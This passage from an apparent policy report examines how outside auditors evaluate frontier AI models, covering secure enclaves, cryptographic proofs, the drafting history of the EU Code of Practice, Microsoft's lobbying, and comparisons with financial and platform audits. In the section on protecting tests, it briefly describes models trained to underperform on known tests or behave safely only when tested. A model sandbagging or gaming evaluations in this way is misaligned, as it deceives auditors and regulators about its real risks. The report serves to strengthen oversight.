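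### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. The chip encrypts whatever the enclave holds in memory. It also signs a fingerprint of the software running inside, so that outsiders can check the software before they send it anything. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a developer and an auditor can use one together:

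1. One side rents a computer with an enclave and starts the agreed software.
2. Both sides check the fingerprint.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor uploads the questions and the evaluation code. Either side can hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.
4. Once both sides approve the code, the enclave runs it and releases the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

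OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this process, tried it in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic. In place of confidential material, they used the small, old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, both public. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the rest of the time was spent preparing the code and getting everyone to approve it.

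A test with real secrets followed two years later. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders were testing a Gemini Flash-Lite model in an enclave without seeing its weights, while Google couldn't see their prompts. AVERI used prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had processed, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

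The pilot showed that organisations would trust an enclave with material they wanted to keep secret. Readers can't judge the model's safety from it, because Trask and colleagues don't publish the model's scores. They report a slowdown of under 5 per cent, but that figure comes from the chip maker Nvidia and wasn't measured in the pilot.

Google's role also weakened the protection for the auditors. An enclave should be safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against its users. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's developer. Its services signed and verified the fingerprint, and outsiders couldn't inspect all of its code for running the model. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and plan to work on them. A pilot run with a cloud provider that has no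 stake in the model would be a stricter test.

The pilot used a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many. OpenMined and its partners warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between processors could reveal secrets about a model, and that researchers would have to solve this before using larger clusters.

Enclaves can also have ordinary software flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several vulnerabilities in an enclave system that Meta built to process private messages. They would have compromised users' privacy, but Meta fixed them all. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes that the technology alone isn't enough to secure an entire system.

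An enclave works best for a fixed set of questions. An auditor who sees a strange answer and wants to try a new kind of experiment may have to write more code and wait for the developer to approve it.

Enclaves can also help the public check a result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that publishes signed test results in a public registry, so that users can verify that the model they are using passed. The tests cost at least 2.2 times as much as they would without the enclave. The US government's research with OpenMined will inform voluntary standards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

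### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the data they used. It relies on mathematics instead of a protected chip. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights, run the auditor's test on its own computers, and return each answer with a proof that those weights produced it. The developer then couldn't secretly substitute a safer model during the audit.

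The auditor would still have to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the model that customers or staff use. The developer would also normally see the test questions, because it runs the calculation. Charnock and colleagues think privacy-preserving tools, including these proofs, probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves are closer to practical use, since they have already run a commercial model on an outsider's private test.

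### Protecting the auditor's tests

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer that has seen an auditor's tests could train its model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. Either would make the model look safer than it is.

Test questions can also end up in training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in the training of roughly half of the 31 models they examined. They also cite evidence that such leaks inflate scores more in larger models.

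To keep their test questions private, auditors mostly rely on contracts and on settings that turn off logging. The EU's limits on logging and storing test data add legal or voluntary commitments, but an auditor still has to trust that the developer follows them and makes no mistakes. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods are particularly poor at protecting evaluators' privacy. An ordinary interface sends the questions to the developer's servers, whereas an enclave can hide them from the developer.

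Auditors can also hold some questions back, as SecureBio does. However, a secret question may lose its value once it passes through a system the developer can read, so the auditor must choose carefully when to use it. With a properly secured enclave, the auditor could reuse the question, which would save the most money on expensive material, such as unpublished software flaws for hacking tests. But OpenMined's pilots tested only questions and answers, and an agent that has to attack a simulated network would be much harder to fit inside an enclave.

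## Why the rules so seldom specify access

Few rules require an outside audit of an AI model, so lawmakers have usually had no reason to specify what auditors must receive. Where a rule does require an audit, its drafters have had no agreed way to work out how much access an auditor needs to check a particular claim. These are the two best-supported explanations. Developers' objections also affected the EU's Code of Practice, though the Code kept much of what they opposed. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation, because the rules for company accounts and large online platforms give auditors access to confidential material.

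The table ranks seven explanations by how well the evidence supports them. The ranking is a judgement, and several of the explanations overlap.

| Rank | Explanation | What it explains well | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most outside audits are voluntary | Why California and New York have no access rules | Why compulsory audits also lack figures for time and computing power |
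| 2 | No agreed method links a claim to the access it needs | Words such as "adequate" and "reasonably necessary" | Why so few rules make auditors report what they had |
| 3 | Lawmakers leave the detail to later standards | Why broad duties arrive without detail | Why the Commission could write its own access rules without waiting |
| 4 | Developers objected | Opposition to numerical targets in the Code | Why the Code still names activations and gradients |
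| 5 | Rules address developers, not auditors | Why an auditor has no way to contest poor access | Why EU platform law addresses companies and still gives auditors access |
| 6 | Secrecy and security | Limits on copying weights | Silence about time and computing power |
| 7 | Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill | Mild complaints in published reports | Why lawmakers, who don't need that goodwill, are vague too |

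### Most outside audits are voluntary

Two of the experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed pointed out that developers give outsiders access to proprietary models voluntarily. The resulting contract binds only those who signed it, so the next auditor can't rely on its terms.

If this explanation is right, we would expect rules that require an outside audit to include an access clause, and most other rules to omit one. The table checks this for the AI rules and for rules in two other fields.

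| Rule | Is an outside audit compulsory? | What must the auditor receive? |
|---|---|---|
| International auditing standards for company accounts | Often, under national company law | All relevant information, and unrestricted access to staff |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, every year, for the largest platforms | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary |
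| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes, if Congress passes it | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| EU Code of Practice | Only for developers that follow the Code, with exemptions | "Adequate" access, time and computing power |
| White House accord | Promised, with no legal penalty | No published terms |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | Nothing |

Every rule that legally requires an audit also requires the company to give the auditor access to something, and the two state laws that don't require audits have no such clause. The White House accord comes closest to an exception, but it creates no legal duty.

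Seven cases are not many, though, and they aren't fully independent, because much of the FRONTIER Act's wording matches the Illinois Act's. The audit duty also may not cause the access clause, since a legislature willing to require audits is probably also willing to make companies open their files.

The explanation also accounts for little. None of the compulsory rules in the table specifies a number of days or a computing budget, and neither the Illinois Act nor the FRONTIER Act mentions fine-tuning. Making audits compulsory seems to give auditors some access without settling what that access includes.

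### No agreed method links a claim to the access it needs

A legislator writing exact terms for a test of a model's hacking ability would have to decide whether the auditor needs fine-tuning or only prompts and a helpful-only model, and whether each run gets 5 million tokens or 50 million. Much of the evidence on these questions is recent. The Code's drafters finished in July 2025, before the sandbagging game, the AuditBench comparison and the 2026 studies of larger token budgets.

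The Code's drafters described good evaluations instead. The glossary in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the final text of the safety chapter, lists ways to show that a result is sound, including large enough samples, measures of statistical significance, and repeated runs under different conditions. An auditor could use this list to argue that access is inadequate if a rate limit prevents a large enough sample.

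But to put a number on "large enough", somebody must first decide how rare a failure has to be before it stops mattering. By the calculation used earlier for rare answers, an auditor needs about 3,000 answers, all harmless, to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 to be equally confident that it is below 1 in 100,000. At 2,000 tokens an answer, that is 6 million tokens or 600 million. There is no agreed threshold. Under the Code, each developer writes its own criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, so the drafters could hardly have derived one computing budget for everyone.

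This explains well why the rules seldom specify what access auditors must get, but it is a weak explanation for why they seldom require that access to be reported. Reporting that an auditor had eight days and an API requires no theory of evaluation, yet only two of the 21 frameworks in the Audit Cards study asked for such a statement.

The interviews in that study suggest a more ordinary reason. Two interviewees said policymakers are short of time and technical knowledge and read evaluation reports only at a high level. Staufer and colleagues concluded that auditors use the reports more than policymakers do. Policymakers who don't read the methods section are unlikely to notice that it omits the auditor's access. Two interviews are weak evidence, but this explanation fits the counts better than the idea that access is technically difficult to report.

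### Lawmakers leave the detail to later standards

Staufer and colleagues didn't find the gaps very surprising, because rules for a new technology tend to become specific gradually. A law sets a broad duty, and codes, guidance and industry norms then fill in the details.

The AI Act left the detail to the Code of Practice, and the Code's drafters expected a standard to take over from it. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a possible bridge until the adoption of a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written to support an EU law.

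Standards bodies may not supply the detail either. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST began work on a standard for testing and evaluating AI. NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes an overarching framework to help people choose suitable methods. It rules out prescriptive recommendations and detailed technical specifications on the grounds that the field is changing too fast. An appendix would summarize particular methods.

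The process would also be slow. NIST planned to turn the outline into a preliminary draft and submit it to an American committee. If the committee liked the draft, it would propose the text to the international bodies ISO and IEC, whose members would then negotiate it. NIST expected to have no more influence over the result than any ordinary contributor.

The outline mostly treats missing information as a given. It says AI systems are hard to test partly because some or all of the training data may be unavailable to the evaluator. That is a sensible approach for a business checking software it has bought from a distant supplier. But in an audit of the developer itself, the data is unavailable only because the developer hasn't handed it over, and a rule could require it to do so.

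The outline covers every kind of AI testing and was open for comment, so it is weak evidence of what a standard for frontier audits would contain. But it does show the difficulty with deferral, which is that each body can reasonably leave the detail to the next, and the last body can decline to provide it for the same reason.

Leaving the terms of access to a later standard is also a choice. When the European Commission needed access for its own experts, it set the terms in Regulation 2026/1755 without waiting for a standard. The regulation names weights, source code and hosting infrastructure.

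### The external-evaluator clause, draft by draft

The Code of Practice is the best place to see whether developers' objections made the rules vaguer, because its drafts are public. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office wrote it in several rounds between late 2024 and July 2025.

| Version | Outside testing before release | Terms for outside evaluators | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Left to AI Office guidance, where available | None in the clause |
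| Second draft, December 2024 | Required if the model may add risk or the developer lacks expertise | "Sufficient" access, information, time and resources; "non-restrictive" access after release | Suggested targets, including access within 30 days of a request |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Emphasis on grey- or white-box access, according to Microsoft | The drafters dropped the targets |
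| Final Code, July 2025 | Required, with two exemptions | "Adequate" access, including activations and gradients "as appropriate" | 20 business days, as an example |

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quoted the clause in the first draft and noted that the AI Act did not yet provide for outside audits. Developers repeatedly used this gap to argue that the drafters were adding a legal duty the legislators had left out.

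The drafters received 354 written submissions on that version. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) summarises the dispute over outside testing. Developers worried that there were too few competent assessors, that outside testing would be onerous, and that it could become a system of approval before release. Other groups wanted mandatory testing. In response, the drafters narrowed the cases in which a developer needed an outside assessor. They also made clear that a developer could disagree with the assessor's recommendations and still release the model.

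All sides asked for more detail on who would count as an adequate assessor, and the drafters responded with criteria for expertise, security and independence. They made much less effort to define adequate access. The AI Office has since proposed a scoring system for evaluators, but no equivalent for the access they get.

The second draft was still more demanding than the final Code in several ways. Developers would have worked towards giving more evaluators grey- and white-box access, subject to weighing the drawbacks for security. For the most severe risks, they would have put roughly as much effort into elicitation as into their leading non-safety research projects.

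One suggested target was for engineering hours spent on elicitation for the highest risk tier to reach 75 per cent of those spent on the company's largest non-safety project. If that project took 40,000 hours, elicitation would take 30,000, or about 15 people working for a year. Another target was for other people to have reproduced half of the evaluations a developer relied on for the highest tier. The developer would have had difficulty meeting that target without giving somebody the means to rerun the evaluations.

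These numbers would have helped outside auditors less than they seem to. The developer's own staff could have worked all the engineering hours, and "other people" could have meant another team in the same company. The 30-day target concerned outsiders, but only after release. Even at its most detailed, the draft set no minimum number of days or tokens for an outside evaluator testing an unreleased model.

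### What Microsoft asked for

Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, Microsoft's German subsidiary, attacked these provisions in two papers it sent to Germany's economy ministry on February 10 and April 8, 2025. Both papers are in the German parliament's lobby register. Neither names its author, but Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) identifies the company.

In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft objected to giving external evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. It argued that this went far beyond existing norms, in which developers gave access to selected assessors under strict guidelines and security and confidentiality restrictions. It wanted the Code to recognise other kinds of outside scrutiny after release, such as independent research and bug bounties (rewards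 for people who report flaws).

Microsoft described the norm accurately, but the drafters were trying to change it, so pointing out that they had gone beyond it was a weak objection. Bug bounties also can't replace most audits, because someone looking for flaws in a released product can't test a helpful-only model or find out whether the company followed its safety policy.

The company had a better argument against the target for engineering hours. It thought the target would lock in current methods instead of encouraging automation. A developer that built good elicitation software might get better results in far fewer hours but would miss the target.

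In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the drafters to make external assessment optional and to replace the emphasis on grey- and white-box access, data and computing resources with a more flexible approach. Its main legal argument rested on Recital 114 of the AI Act, which allows internal or external testing. It also argued that the science of evaluation was young, expert assessors were few, and nobody had established criteria for judging whether their tests were valid.

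Microsoft suggested encouraging an outside assessment only if the model posed additional risks and the developer lacked the expertise to assess them but could find a qualified assessor. Under that rule, a company with a strong internal safety team would never be encouraged to seek an outside assessment, which would remove this check from the companies that build the most capable models.

Comparing the second draft with the final Code shows what Microsoft and other critics gained, and what they didn't.

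| Provision in the second draft | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Survived, and a developer can't avoid it by pointing to its own expertise |
| Time, computing power and engineering support | Survived as "adequate", with 20 business days as an example |
| Working towards grey- and white-box access for more evaluators | Replaced by a list that includes activations and gradients, "as appropriate" |
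| "Non-restrictive" access after release | Replaced by free access for an "adequate number" of evaluators |
| Access within 30 days of a request | Removed |
| Elicitation effort to match leading non-safety research | Removed, along with the targets for engineering hours |
| Publication after a 60-day notice period | Tightened to a delay of normally no more than 30 business days, or about six weeks |

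Microsoft didn't get its largest request, but it got much of what it wanted on numerical targets. On some points the final Code is more specific than the draft Microsoft criticized. Under the second draft, external evaluators would get "sufficient" access, while the final Code lists the internals they may need. Microsoft's objections therefore help explain the missing figures, but not the general vagueness, which was there from the start.

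The documents also don't show that Microsoft caused any of these changes. The April paper went to Germany's economy ministry, which wasn't writing the Code, and arrived nine days after the drafters' deadline for written comments. Microsoft may have made the same points to the drafters directly, since the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) mentions workshops held specially for model developers. But the drafters also received 336 submissions on the second draft, and they had their own reasons for dropping the targets. They said they wanted a simpler text, and one of their drafting principles was to avoid unnecessary proxy measures, and engineering hours are clearly a proxy.

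Bitkom, a German digital industry association, welcomed the shift away from prescribed safety methods and toward results. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, praised the final Code's protection of trade secrets. BSA represents Microsoft, and the lobby register lists the company as a member of Bitkom, so the two groups' support doesn't independently confirm Microsoft's case.

CAIDP, a digital policy research group, asked instead for firm requirements and independent evaluation protocols, complaining that the phrase "are encouraged" appeared 30 times in the second draft. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged that big companies could mostly comply with even the most intensive requirements, although he had other concerns about the draft. His judgment weakens any claim that the drafters had to soften the original terms because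 they were impossible to meet.

### Secrecy, and two fields that specify access anyway

Security concerns influenced the Code's wording. The second draft made deeper access depend on weighing its benefits against the risk to the model, and also told developers to limit how many people could reach the weights directly. A developer could cite that limit when refusing a request for deeper access.

Secrecy doesn't seem to prevent rulemakers from specifying access, because rules in some other fields with valuable secrets do specify it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and testers who try to break into their computer systems. Audits of company accounts and online platforms are useful comparisons because both have written rules about what the auditor gets.

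The International Standards on Auditing, which many countries use for company accounts, deal with access before the work begins. Under ISA 210, the auditor must get management to agree to provide:

- all the information management knows of that is relevant to preparing the accounts
- any further information the auditor requests for the audit
- unrestricted access to the people from whom the auditor decides it needs evidence

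If management won't agree, the auditor must normally turn the job down. The auditor must also refuse if management proposes limits that would make an opinion impossible, unless the law requires the audit to go ahead.

ISA 705 covers the company that agrees and then withholds evidence. Suppose an AI auditor worked under the same rules, and the developer refused to hand over the transcripts of its own hacking tests:

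1. The auditor asks management to lift the restriction.
2. If management refuses, the auditor tells the people who oversee management, usually the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence. Rerunning the tests might do.
3. If that fails and the gap could hide a serious but contained problem, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves everything except the part it couldn't check.
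4. If the gap could undermine the whole conclusion, the auditor resigns where the law allows it. Otherwise it issues a disclaimer, a formal statement that it can't give an opinion.

An auditor who issues a qualified opinion or a disclaimer has to explain why in the report. The standard therefore creates pressure to give access and puts any lack of access on public record.

Neither standard lists every document or sets a number of hours, and "all relevant information" is about as vague as "adequate access". But the financial auditor decides whom it needs to question, and a refusal has a fixed effect on the report. Under the Code, the developer first decides what is adequate, and an auditor who gets too little can sign the same kind of report as one who got everything. SecureBio's policy of disclosing insufficient access resembles ISA 705, but it is voluntary.

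Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are more like AI audits, because the auditors have to examine software that companies guard carefully. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer the auditor's questions, and not hamper or unduly influence the work. An auditor who couldn't examine something has to explain why in the report.

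Delegated Regulation 2024/436 specifies that the company must supply information about its internal controls and the relevant computer systems, and explain the relevant algorithms. The Commission required this explanation even though a recommendation algorithm is a trade secret. The Act deals with confidentiality mainly at the publication stage. Companies can remove confidential information from the public version of the audit report, but regulators receive the complete one.

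These comparisons have limits, because someone who steals a model's weights has the product itself, not just the secrets found in a company's accounts. Secrecy is therefore still a fair explanation for caution about weights, and perhaps for the phrase "as appropriate" beside activations and gradients. It can't explain why the rules don't specify resources, since a rule giving every auditor 20 business days and 4 billion tokens would reveal nothing about how the model works.

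### Rules for developers, and evaluators who can't refuse

The AI Act and the Code address the companies that provide models. The Code includes outside evaluation as one way for a developer to assess its own risks, which helps explain why evaluators can't contest poor access before a release.

What counts as "best practice" under the final Code also depends on what developers accept, so a company could argue that ten days is best practice if most developers give evaluators ten days. The second draft, by contrast, counted an evaluation method as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best. The final Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, which gives an auditor a higher standard to appeal to, but it doesn't say whose opinion decides what meets that standard.

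Rules addressed to companies can still be clear about access. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give auditors access, and the AI rules could require the same of developers. A rule for auditors would be useful mainly for setting out when they should refuse a job or qualify a conclusion.

Evaluators could adopt such a rule themselves, and their own standard, AEF-1, includes part of it. But the rule is hard to enforce because evaluators depend on developers. A financial auditor can turn down bad terms partly because every other qualified auditor has to follow the same standard. If METR or SecureBio turned down a week of access, the developer could offer the week to somebody else, or test the model using only its own staff unless a rule required an outsider. The evaluator would lose its chance to influence the release.

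Evaluators' dependence on developers explains why they accept poor terms, but it is a weaker explanation for why lawmakers fail to improve those terms. Evaluators have publicly asked for better access, in AEF-1 and in the open letter of September 2026, so lawmakers can't easily claim that nobody told them. Dependence may still have reduced the evidence lawmakers have seen. Three experts interviewed for the Audit Cards study described tension between the timing of audits and the commercial pressure to release models quickly, but the interviews offered anonymity.

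### The case for leaving access open

Some of the vagueness may be wise. A token budget that was generous in 2024 could be far too small for an agent that works for days, and a list of today's interpretability tools would soon be out of date. The third draft calls for a Code that the AI Office can update quickly, and NIST gave the pace of change as its reason for avoiding detail altogether.

This is a good argument against putting numbers in a statute, but a less persuasive one against putting them in guidance that officials can revise every six months. Some useful standards also don't go out of date, because what they require changes with circumstances. Two examples are giving auditors whatever access the developer's own evaluators had and matching what a realistic attacker could spend. The second draft's comparison with a company's leading research projects would also have adjusted as those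 projects grew, but measuring it in hours was a weakness.

Another worry is that developers will treat a minimum as a maximum. If a rule requires 20 business days, a developer may see no reason to offer 30, even for a new method that needs them. That risk is real, but giving a figure only as an example isn't obviously better. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 more than a year after the Code gave 20 as its example. Anthropic may not have counted that work as its external evaluation under the Code, so this doesn't prove a breach, but it suggests that an example figure isn't reliable even as a minimum. Requiring developers to give written reasons for refusing more time would reduce the risk that a minimum becomes a maximum.

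Developers also feared that outside testing would become a requirement for approval before release. Strict access terms would add to that risk if an auditor could delay a launch until it had everything on a list. The approach in ISA 705 avoids most of the problem because the auditor reports what it couldn't check, and the company decides whether to go ahead with a qualified opinion attached. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, a regulator could reasonably want more than that, but then the regulator should have the power to stop the release.

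The objection that access rules could exclude small auditors deserves the most care. The second draft required assessors to have security protocols sufficient for the access they received, so a rule that made white-box access standard could shut out a university group that can't protect weights. Staufer and colleagues warn that full reporting would also be hardest on small organisations. Microsoft made a related objection to the qualifications in the third draft, such as a PhD, because it thought they would favour one type of assessor without evidence that the credential mattered.

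Requirements on auditors favour large firms, but requirements on developers can favour small ones. A big consultancy can buy its own tokens and negotiate its own contract, while a group of four researchers can do neither. Requiring developers to provide computing power, engineering help and a secure place to work would therefore be most useful to the auditors with the least money.
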